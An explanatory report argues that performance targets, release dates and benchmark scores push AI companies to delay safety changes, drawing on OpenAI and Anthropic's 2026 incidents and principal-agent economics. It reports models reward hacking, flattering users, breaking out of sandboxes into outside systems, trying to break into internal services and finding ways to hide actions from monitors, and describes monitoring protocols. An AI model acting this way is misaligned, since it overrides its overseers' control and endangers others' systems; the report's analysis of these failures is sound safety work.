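# How performance targets, release schedules and evaluation scores discourage safety changes in AI companies

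## The claim, and how AI companies measure and release models

AI companies judge much of their work by numbers and dates, such as how many people use a chatbot each day, how a new model scores on a programming test, and whether it ships on the planned day. These numbers are called *metrics*. A *target* is a date, or a value of a metric, that managers expect people to reach and judge them by. A change that makes a model safer often lowers a metric or pushes back a date, but metrics rarely count the harm it prevents as anyone's achievement. The claim is that this imbalance leads AI companies to make safety changes later than their stated aims call for, or to make smaller ones.

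A team at an AI company might have a chatbot update due for release on Friday. The update scores well on tests, and trial users prefer it to the old version and come back more often. But two colleagues who have spent days talking to it think it agrees too readily with users, even when their beliefs could lead them to harm, and no test checks for this. The team can release the update on Friday or hold it for some weeks while engineers build a test, retrain the model and repeat the trials. If the team waits, everyone in the company will see the missed date, but hardly anyone will know that the delay kept a user from harm. OpenAI faced roughly this choice in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and decided to release it.

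### From a trained model to a release

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of an AI system into six stages: gathering data, pre-training, post-training, combining the model with other software, deployment, and monitoring and updating after deployment. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has learned general patterns from a huge amount of text and other material but needs post-training before most people could use it. Post-training takes less computing but a lot of human labour, and developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. Test scores therefore help determine when post-training is finished, well before anyone discusses a launch.

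The public knows little about how companies build, evaluate and deploy their most advanced models, as Bengio and colleagues observe. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the company's release process at the time of the April update. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.) Other companies' procedures may differ, and OpenAI has since added to its own.

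According to OpenAI, post-training begins by teaching the new model to imitate examples of good answers written by people or existing models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model answers prompts, the training system rates each answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, which cover correctness and helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. Engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one candidate for release. The numerical output of this stage is a set of reward scores.

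The candidate then goes through capability tests on fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding and conversation. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be, and uses them to choose which candidates to keep. For one update, engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

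Safety tests come in two kinds. Failing a *blocking evaluation* stops a release. In early 2025, OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with an attack. The company records the result of a *tracking evaluation*, but a bad result does not by itself stop a release. OpenAI used its tests for deception and for hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) mainly in this second way, so a model could do badly on deception and still be released on time. After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat deception and hallucination as grounds for blocking a launch.

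The range of tests has also grown. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced simulated multi-turn conversations that test for self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to preview how a candidate model might behave in realistic use. OpenAI also has outside specialists evaluate dangerous capabilities, review its testing methods and probe models in their own fields.

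In expert trials, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk with the model and report whether it behaves as the company intends, without giving it a score. In an *A/B test*, a small share of users get the new version, and the company compares their behaviour with that of users who keep the old one. It measures how often they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which answers they prefer side by side, and how much they use the product. OpenAI lists the expert trials before the A/B test, but in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone ran its check after the test. By then, the company already had favourable user figures to set against any doubts the team had.

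The last step is to decide when to release the model. For an ordinary update, managers weigh the scores against the expert testers' opinions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a longer procedure for models that might bring severe new risks. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Any model whose capabilities cross a stated threshold must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model that crosses a higher threshold must also have them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In May 2026, OpenAI still called this framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The framework includes a risk among those it tracks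 most closely only if the risk meets five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure it.

AI companies seldom publish how they appraise their staff, so any account of who is responsible for which metric is partly inferred from who does the work. Researchers are presumably responsible for reward and capability scores, and safety teams for whether a model passes its blocking evaluations. Executives are mainly responsible for release dates. The rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure for the people who ran ChatGPT as a product by April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that staff objectives in AI companies reward releases, growth and scaling, while safety reviewers have no veto. This is a general judgement about the industry, based on parallels with past disasters. OpenAI's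 written rules support at least the claim about the veto, since the advisory group makes recommendations and the leadership decides.

### Safety changes and discouraged changes

A *safety change* is a change to a model, its training, its testing or its infrastructure, made to reduce the chance or size of harm. Examples include giving less weight to users' approval in training, adding a blocking evaluation, and monitoring a model more closely while engineers test it. The *retooling cost* of such a change consists of the engineering work, paused output, lost performance, delay and ongoing running costs that result from it.

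A *discouraged change* is a safety change that would serve the company's own stated safety aims but that its targets lead it to delay, weaken or drop. The term does not cover changes that critics want but that go beyond those aims.

The definition is hard to apply when a safety change would also make a model less useful. Suppose a safety team proposes that a model refuse every question about viruses. Fewer people could misuse the model, but nurses, students and vaccine researchers would find it useless. A company that rejects the proposal may be exercising sound judgement, because it also aims to serve legitimate users. OpenAI, for instance, scores its models both on avoiding unsafe answers and on complying with harmless requests. But growth figures also roughly measure usefulness to legitimate users, so a manager worried about the figures and a manager worried about nurses would give the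 same reason for rejecting the proposal. A narrower proposal helps to distinguish the two motives. If a filter could block only the dangerous questions but would delay the release by three weeks, nurses would lose almost nothing, and a company that rejected the filter too would probably be protecting its release date.

### The argument in four premises

1. Safety changes cost measured output in the short run.
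2. Companies judge decision-makers on that output, while most of the benefit of a safety change goes unmeasured.
3. User metrics, release dates and evaluation scores carry this pressure into particular decisions.
4. Competition raises the price of lost output and lost time.

If all four hold, safety changes will tend to come later or be smaller than the company's own aims warrant, though a determined executive can override this tendency in any given case.

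The claim depends mostly on companies measuring the drawbacks of a safety change more closely than its benefits. If they tracked both equally well, a manager could defend a delay with figures, but often the figures for the benefits do not exist. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A team that fixed this fault would therefore have seen almost no improvement in benchmark scores.

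Kroll and colleagues report the same pressure in older industries. Incentives there steer effort towards better performance and away from risk assessment, which people tend to see as a source of cost and delay. Their cases include the Boeing 737 MAX and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, before which NASA had gradually come to accept known faults. Diane Vaughan named this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. These cases support the claim by analogy, since an aircraft maker's incentives resemble those of an AI company in some ways, but they are not evidence of how often AI companies give in to such incentives.

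Metrics can also help safety. If a company won't release a model until it passes a safety test, everyone who wants to release on time has a reason to fix the fault, or to find a way to pass the test without fixing it. The argument is therefore weakest for harms that such a test already covers well, and strongest for faults like the one the two colleagues noticed in the chatbot.

This argument resembles a familiar one from economics but explains a different problem. Bengio and colleagues point out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that a company has less reason to pay to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. That would explain why a company aims for less safety than society would choose. The four premises concern a company that falls short of its own aims, which can happen even if its leaders sincerely want to prevent the harm and would pay to do so. The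 remedies therefore differ. Making a company liable for damage changes its aims, but a manager whose bonus depends on a release date may behave much as before.

Competition adds to the pressure but isn't essential to it, since a company with no rivals could still reward its staff for hitting dates. A company that holds back a model for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, as Bengio and colleagues note. Companies can also respond abruptly to a rival's success. OpenAI's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2025, two weeks after Google released a model that outperformed OpenAI's best, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Leaders use such a declaration to tell employees to drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on a single goal, so the effect on safety work depends largely on whether managers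 class it as lower priority.

### Reward hacking and ignorance

Two other problems produce similar headlines. One is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high training score without doing the task as its developers intended. A coding model might alter the tests that grade its program instead of fixing the program. Here, too, a number no longer measures what it was meant to measure, but the fault arises in training and could occur in a company whose managers had no targets. Reward hacking becomes relevant to this report when people's decisions are involved. If engineers know that a model can cheat on a training task, and a manager leaves the task in place because rebuilding it would delay the model, the rebuilding is a discouraged change.

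The other is ignorance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a limited internal trial of a model built for long-running tasks, in which staff saw failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Before the failures appeared, nobody had a specific repair to put off, and once they appeared, the company accepted an interruption. But a company can also be ignorant of a fault because it declined to fund the test that would have found it. Whether such a case counts depends on whether somebody had asked for the test and what answer they got.

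### What a case has to show

These explanations are easy to confuse, so a documented case strongly supports the argument only if it meets three conditions. First, someone recorded a warning before the decision, which rules out ignorance. Second, the company had an alternative, such as a delay, a smaller release or an extra safeguard; otherwise its targets did not change the outcome. Third, the people who overruled the warning gave a metric or a date as their reason. Otherwise, they may have thought the warning was mistaken or the remedy was worse than the risk.

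Later harm is not one of the criteria, because whether harm occurs depends on luck as well as on how careful the company was. The standard also favours cases with written records that leaked or that the company chose to publish. A collection of such cases can therefore establish that the mechanism exists, but not how common it is.

In September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* described emails in which two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper viewed the messages, so both the warning and the reason given are on record. There is less evidence that an alternative was available. The employees said that the company added no security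 protocols, which implies that it could have, but this does not show how much time further monitoring would have taken. The case for calling it a discouraged change partly depends on that. OpenAI's spokesman said that the company takes any security concern seriously, while acknowledging "a need to move faster" on security.

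## What a safety change costs an AI developer

The first premise is that safety changes reduce measured output in the short run. The burden on the developer has five parts: engineering work, output paused during that work, the ongoing overhead of running the finished safeguard, lost capability and delay.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI both made large safety changes in 2026 and described them publicly. Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves. Each had reason to make its safety effort look large, but also to assure customers and investors that it was still moving quickly, so their accounts could mislead in either direction.

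### Engineering work at Anthropic

A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a training task with an automatic score. Faulty scoring allows reward hacking, and if the task is broken, cheating may be the only way to earn a reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes a disproportionate share of its models' misbehaviour to such defects and describes how the company tried to remove them.

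In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also added excessive disclaimers, which earned a reward that Anthropic had intended for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version saved before the model learned these habits, and changed the training environments.

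By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them and finding faults faster than staff could filter or fix them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, and a person had to rule on each flag. Reviewers dismissed some valid flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't say why. Reviewers may have wanted to keep training on schedule, or the monitors may have raised so many false alarms that reviewers stopped trusting them. The dismissals are therefore weak evidence that targets influenced anyone. The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag and trying to make the monitors more precise.

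Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Engineers traced the fault to configuration errors in the software behind the environments, and also found other problems in code that had become messy over time.

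In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. Some teams rebuilt the environment software and the review process, while the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repair. Every repaired environment also had to pass a new review before it could be used in another training run. Anthropic doesn't say that training stopped during the freeze, so the month shouldn't be counted as lost training.

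A second effort also began in early April, when the security team directed a company-wide drive to strengthen defences. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pre-training and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers stayed for two to three months, the effort took roughly 25 to 38 person-years of their time. This estimate excludes the researchers' time and any revenue the paused features would have earned.

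The drive missed the tests that outside partners ran on Anthropic's models, and in July the company reported that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during such tests. Anthropic then also paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the use of its higher-risk RL environments on them. It wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (isolated computing environments), according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. On 31 August, some environments were still awaiting manual review or a better monitor.

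### Paused output and monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI made its changes more quickly. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down the computing service it used for training, after its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) on the latest models intended for release. The company also held back its largest planned RL run. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

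Most of the engineering consisted of moving workloads, which are separate computing jobs such as a training run or an evaluation. Engineers reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under new controls, while others needed more changes first, such as stronger isolation for model-written code. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads first. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it set a still higher standard for Astra's workloads. Many of them were still on hold on 18 August.

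OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, so it would also be hard to say how much of the cost the break-in caused.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more detail on the paused output. Computing power for RL training fell sharply after 20 July, and most of what Astra-class experiments used until 6 August went on testing the new safeguards. After the August restrictions, researchers instead moved most of the freed computing power to other models. In the following week, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been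 using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

If researchers spent those weeks on less valuable experiments, OpenAI lost the difference in value even if its chips stayed busy. The allocation figures don't show how large that loss was, but they do suggest that restricting one model causes a much smaller loss than shutting down a service on which every model depends.

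The new monitoring is an ongoing overhead. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and available reasoning. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the monitored inference (running a model, as opposed to adjusting it), though the figure varies a good deal between workloads.

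The 20% overhead applies to the inference that OpenAI monitors, not to all of its computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company hasn't disclosed what share of its computing it monitors. If monitored inference made up a tenth of all computing, the overhead would be 2% of the total, and if it made up half, 10%. OpenAI said that it would not pass the cost on to customers.

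There are few independent estimates of what a safety change costs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that experts put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face break-in at between $4 million and $15 million. That excludes the rebuilding that followed, and the total remains unknown. By comparison, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, which is about $15 million every seven hours.

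Anyone who budgeted for OpenAI's August security work as a single expense would have budgeted too little, because more work followed. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. This pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and they found services that staff had misconfigured and unknown flaws in open-source software. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that assess AI risks, reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said that it had patched every flaw affecting its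 production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

### Lost capability and delay

There are fewer published figures for lost capability than for anything else a developer gives up to make a safety change. When OpenAI prepared Astra for release, it warned that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to extract forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't report how often the safeguards interrupt honest users, so readers can't tell how much usefulness OpenAI gave up for this gain in safety.

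Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists very strict biology filtering and the delay of Mythos among the decisions that show his company's commitment to safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator thezvi agrees that the decisions on Amodei's list cost the company a lot, but says other considerations forced several of them. Neither gives a figure for the loss. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the capability a model loses when developers make it safer. The size of this loss depends heavily on which abilities they test.

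The cost of a delay is easier to estimate in money, at least roughly. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of a new base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. In the filing, made in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns that such pauses can delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Companies list many risks in these documents that never materialise, so the warning shows that Anthropic's leaders recognise the cost, but not that the company lost any sales.

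AI developers depend heavily on new models for revenue. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that OpenAI earned about $6 billion while GPT-5 was its flagship, from August to December 2025. If GPT-5 had launched two weeks later and its successor had still arrived on time, that period would have been roughly a tenth shorter.

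A week's delay costs a company the difference between what it would have earned with the new model and what it earns with the old one. OpenAI would not necessarily have lost a tenth of the $6 billion, because that sum includes everything the company sold, and most customers would have kept paying for the older models. Similarly, a week's delay would not necessarily cost Anthropic a full week's revenue, which averaged about $630 million in the first half of 2026. Nobody outside the companies can calculate the actual loss, and managers may have only a rough idea of it.

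### What outsiders can check

Outsiders often learn of a pause only when the company announces it. In mid-August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic was arguing that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. On 31 August, it disclosed several weeks of pauses in some training environments. Both statements can be true because the pauses covered only part of the training, but outsiders could not have inferred the pauses from the earlier statement.

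In November, after an independent 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research, METR reported that the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The April freeze and the staff reassignments fall within this period, so they didn't prevent a large overall acceleration. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR did not study the freeze, and scores might have risen faster without it. Even so, the finding makes it hard to argue that a month of repairs does a developer serious or lasting damage.

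Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its systems similar to that of its own risk assessors, and METR can publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. With that access, METR could in principle check the company's account of what a safety change costs.

### When a safety change pays for itself

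In a hypothetical example, a team produces output worth 100 units a week. A safety change would halve its output for four weeks, losing 200 units. After that, the safeguard would take 5 units a week to run and prevent harm worth 8 units a week. The table gives the running totals.

| Weeks since the start | Harm prevented | Output lost | Balance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 | 72 | 245 | −173 |
| 26 | 176 | 310 | −134 |
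| 52 | 384 | 440 | −56 |
| 71 | 536 | 535 | +1 |
| 104 | 800 | 700 | +100 |

After the first four weeks, the change gains 3 units a week (8 minus 5). It needs 200 ÷ 3, or about 67, more weeks to recover the initial loss, so it breaks even near week 71. A first quarterly review would show a loss of 173 units, and after a year the change would still look like a mistake. The change is worth making, but only someone who judges it over a year and a half or more will see that. If the manager who made it moves to another job before week 71, a successor gets the benefit.

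A longer review period helps only if someone counts the prevented harm. If the company measures only output, the loss grows from 245 units after one quarter to 700 after two years, so a longer review makes the change look worse. The benefit of 8 units a week is also only an estimate, and a small error in it matters a lot. If the true benefit were 6 units a week, the change would not break even until week 204, and at 5 units or below it would never break even.

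To learn what its repairs prevent, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. The experiment shows that faulty environments can cause serious misbehaviour. But they made up a far larger share of the experiment than of normal training, where Anthropic had flagged somewhat more than a tenth of environments, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm the April freeze prevented.

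The initial loss matters as much as the benefit. If the team could make up 85% of its lost output by switching to other projects, as OpenAI's researchers did with their chips in August, the initial loss would shrink from 200 units to 30, and the change would break even in week 14, just after the first quarterly review. A developer with other useful work ready can therefore accept safety changes that would seem too damaging to a developer with a single project.

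Whether a safeguard recovers its cost also depends on how long it is used. In the example, a safeguard built for one model would end with a loss of 134 units if customers abandoned that model after 26 weeks. Better sandboxes or a better review process can serve one model after another, which gives them time to recover their cost. Much of the spending at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 was on longer-lasting changes like these.

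### Why the cost grows with delay

Postponing a safety change often increases the work it requires, because engineers keep building new systems around the old design. For instance, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same shared credential to reach an internal store of software packages. This was convenient, and each new workload could use the credential with almost no extra work. But when AI agents exploited the store, the weakness affected many workloads at once. In early July, engineers took two days to remove the credential from new workloads and block the vulnerable paths they knew of. A fuller repair meant isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services. In its late-August technical report on the incident, OpenAI described that work as still in progress.

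In the invented example, suppose the initial loss of 200 units comes from converting 20 systems at 10 units each. If the manager waits a year and 40 systems then rely on the old design, the initial loss is 400 units, and recovering it takes about 133 weeks instead of 67. The change was already hard to justify at a quarterly review, and each postponement makes it harder, even though nobody decided to abandon it.

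Delay also makes it harder to correct a model in training. When engineers go back to a saved version, they lose all the training since then, including any that was sound. Anthropic lost only three days in February because it noticed the bad habits early. If it had taken three weeks to notice them, it would have had to discard three weeks of training or find a way to train the habits out. Anthropic had faced a similar problem before with Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to reward hack it detected only late in training.

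Delaying a repair can save money. Engineers may retire an old system before anyone needs to repair it, and better tools may make the repair cheaper. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon. But this reasoning works only if the tools improve faster than the number of dependent systems grows. Anthropic improved its monitoring with each generation of models and still found, by spring 2026, that its monitoring could not keep up with new environments.

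### Safety changes that improve the product

Some safety changes may have no net downside for the developer, because they also make the product better. Repairing broken training tasks is probably one of them. In May 2026, an OpenAI training run gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. The agent spent a long time looking for a workaround and tried to break into an internal service. This used up computing power and gave the model practice in breaking rules. A working task would have been safer and more useful.

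OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board while looking for ways to succeed. If many of them are impossible, removing them would make the test more accurate and give agents less reason to cheat. But some may only be very hard, and hard tasks are useful for measuring the strongest models.

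This objection limits the first premise but doesn't refute it. Repairs to training environments can improve models enough to justify the work, and METR's figures are consistent with that. A monitor that uses 20% more computing, or a filter that interrupts honest users, brings no such gain unless it attracts customers who value the added safety. Even when repairs do improve models, the benefit comes later. Anthropic's engineers spent about a month rebuilding and re-certifying environments before any new model could benefit. If they had been judged by the number of new environments they produced, they would have scored very poorly for April.

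## Why measured work displaces unmeasured safety work

If companies judge people on measured output, and most of the benefit of a safety change goes unmeasured, we would expect people to put less effort into safety, even if they care about it. For example, an engineer whose manager counts new training environments does not raise that count by repairing old ones.

Steven Kerr described the general pattern in 1975 as the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. An organisation rewards one kind of behaviour, and its managers are disappointed when they don't get another. Kerr encouraged organisations to reward the behaviour they wanted, according to *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a chapter about how later researchers used his idea.

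This advice is hard to follow if the manager can't tell whether B has happened. An AI company can count the models it releases but not the accidents that careful testing prevented. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out what an employer should do when it can measure only part of a job.

### One employee, two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics argued that a fixed wage would be better, because teachers paid this way may work harder on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Teachers can also raise scores without teaching. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher was caught giving students the answers to statewide tests to improve her own rating.

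In the model, an employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance, and the employee decides how much effort to put into each task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are content to work up to some limit and need extra pay only to go beyond it. An employee on a fixed wage therefore still works and is willing to divide their time between tasks as the employer asks.

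Suppose an engineer has two tasks, raising a model's benchmark score and checking the model for dangerous behaviour. The tasks are equally tiring per hour, so she cares only about her total hours per day, *t*. Her discomfort from working *t* hours is (*t* − 10)²/2, which is zero at 10 hours and rises if she works more or less. With no bonus, she works 10 hours and divides them as her manager asks, say six on the benchmark and four on safety.

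The manager then offers the engineer a bonus of 2 units for each hour of benchmark work. Beyond the tenth hour, the strain of working a little longer is equivalent to losing *t* − 10 units per hour, so she stops at 12 hours, where the strain equals the bonus. Safety work is just as tiring and earns nothing, so she spends all 12 hours on the benchmark. The manager gains two hours of work in total but loses all four hours of safety work, even though the engineer values safety as much as before.

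Real engineers would rarely go that far, because the two tasks are seldom perfectly interchangeable. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula covers the cases in between. It uses a number *k* for how much harder an extra hour on one task makes an extra hour on the other, ranging from 0 when the tasks don't compete to 1 when they are fully interchangeable. If an extra hour of either is worth 4 units to the company, nobody can measure safety, and the benchmark measure is moderately noisy, the best bonus for benchmark work is 4(1 − *k*)/(2 − *k*²). That is 2 units at *k* = 0, about 1.1 at *k* = 0.5, and zero at *k* = 1.

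The formula also covers tasks that make each other easier. For example, an engineer who keeps good logs to debug a training run can search them for misbehaviour with little extra effort. If *k* is minus one half, the best bonus rises to about 3.4, because rewarding the measured task now also increases safety work. This requires that doing one task reduces the effort needed for the other, not just that the two tasks are worth more to the company together. So even where repairing training environments makes a better product, paying engineers for the product's scores may not get the repairs done.

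One of the paper's examples resembles the problem of release dates. Contracts for home renovation seldom include a payment for finishing on time, although delays are common and can badly disrupt a household. Contracts for commercial buildings often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to what the buyer can check. A commercial buyer can specify and monitor the quality of the work, while a homeowner wants things that are hard to check, like attention to detail and helpful advice, which a builder paid for speed would neglect. If those things are essential, the best contract in their economic model pays a fixed sum, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. By the same reasoning, a release date is a safer target when the company can test for the AI model's faults.

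### Paying for a noisy measure of safety

The company could also pay for safety work, but any score for that work would depend partly on luck, such as whether a fault showed up during the test. Suppose each task's measure is right on average but noisy, with variance *v*₁ for the benchmark and *v*₂ for safety.

To get both tasks done, the company must pay the same bonus, *b*, for each. If it paid 2 for benchmark work and 1.9 for safety work, the engineer would still spend all her time on the benchmark. With equal bonuses, she works 10 + *b* hours and is again willing to divide those hours as asked. But the noise now makes her pay erratic, and the company has to compensate her for that by an amount that grows with her dislike of risk, *r*, and with both variances.

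If an hour of her time is worth *p* to the company as long as she divides it as asked, the total gain to the two of them is

*p*(10 + *b*) − *b*²/2 − *rb*²(*v*₁ + *v*₂)/2.

The first term is the value of the work, the second is the cost of her effort, and the third is the cost of the risk. The total is greatest when

*b* = *p*/(1 + *r*(*v*₁ + *v*₂)).

The table takes *p* = 4, *r* = 1 and *v*₁ = 1, and makes the safety measure steadily worse.

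| Variance of the safety measure | Best bonus for both tasks | Hours worked | Total gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2 | 12 | 44 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 42 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 41 |
| No usable measure | 0 | 10 | 40 |

The best bonus for benchmark work falls from 2 to 0.5 as the variance of the safety measure rises from 0 to 6, then to zero as the variance rises further, even though the benchmark measure is equally good in every row. When safety scores are unreliable, the manager has to cut both bonuses, because the engineer would drop safety work altogether if only the safety bonus were cut. If the variance were 6 and the company kept both bonuses at 2, the engineer would work 12 hours, but the total gain would be only 32. Both sides could do better with a fixed salary and no measurement.

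More testing can reduce noise, but it can't correct a measure of the wrong thing. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that used the cost of patients' past care as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients in the United States had received less care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias but missed it because of the proxy they chose. If a company paid staff for a safety score with a fault like this, they would have a financial incentive to overlook the same people.

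The model supports the second premise less than it first appears to, because it describes what a sensible employer would do. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. On their account, employers often see that rewarding measured work would draw effort away from other work, so they weaken the reward. If AI companies did the same, measured work would displace little safety work. The premise therefore also requires that these companies keep strong rewards for measured work.

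Measured work may well displace unmeasured safety work even where bonuses are small. An engineer who works on a successful launch can gain a promotion, the respect of colleagues and job offers from rival companies. A manager can abolish a bonus but has much less control over these other rewards. Nobody outside the companies has measured how strongly they influence engineers.

### Why prevention earns no credit

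Managers often don't notice when neglected work begins to do damage, and *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why. In its account, output depends on how many hours people work and on the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour produces. Capability declines without upkeep. Maintenance, training and better procedures raise it, but only after a delay of a few months for simple machinery and sometimes several years for product development.

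When output falls short of a target, managers press people to work more. Once staff can't work any more hours, they skip maintenance or documentation to free time for production. Output rises at once because capability takes time to decline.

In an invented example, a team works 40 hours a week, spends 8 of them on upkeep and produces one unit in each of the other 32. When it drops the upkeep, weekly output rises to 40 units, but the team's capability then declines by 2% a week, and output falls below the old level after 12 weeks. Over the first quarter, the team produces about 462 units instead of 416, and its manager looks successful. Over a full year, it produces about 1,300 instead of 1,664. The order is the reverse of the break-even example for safety changes, where the loss comes first and the gain later.

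By the time output falls, managers may have drawn the wrong conclusion about what raised it. Repenning and Sterman imagine a manager who pressures each worker for six more productive hours a week. The workers find two hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by cutting training and improvement. The manager sees only the six-hour gain, and so thinks the pressure was three times as effective as it was. When output later drops, the manager is likely to conclude that people are slacking again and apply more pressure. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap.

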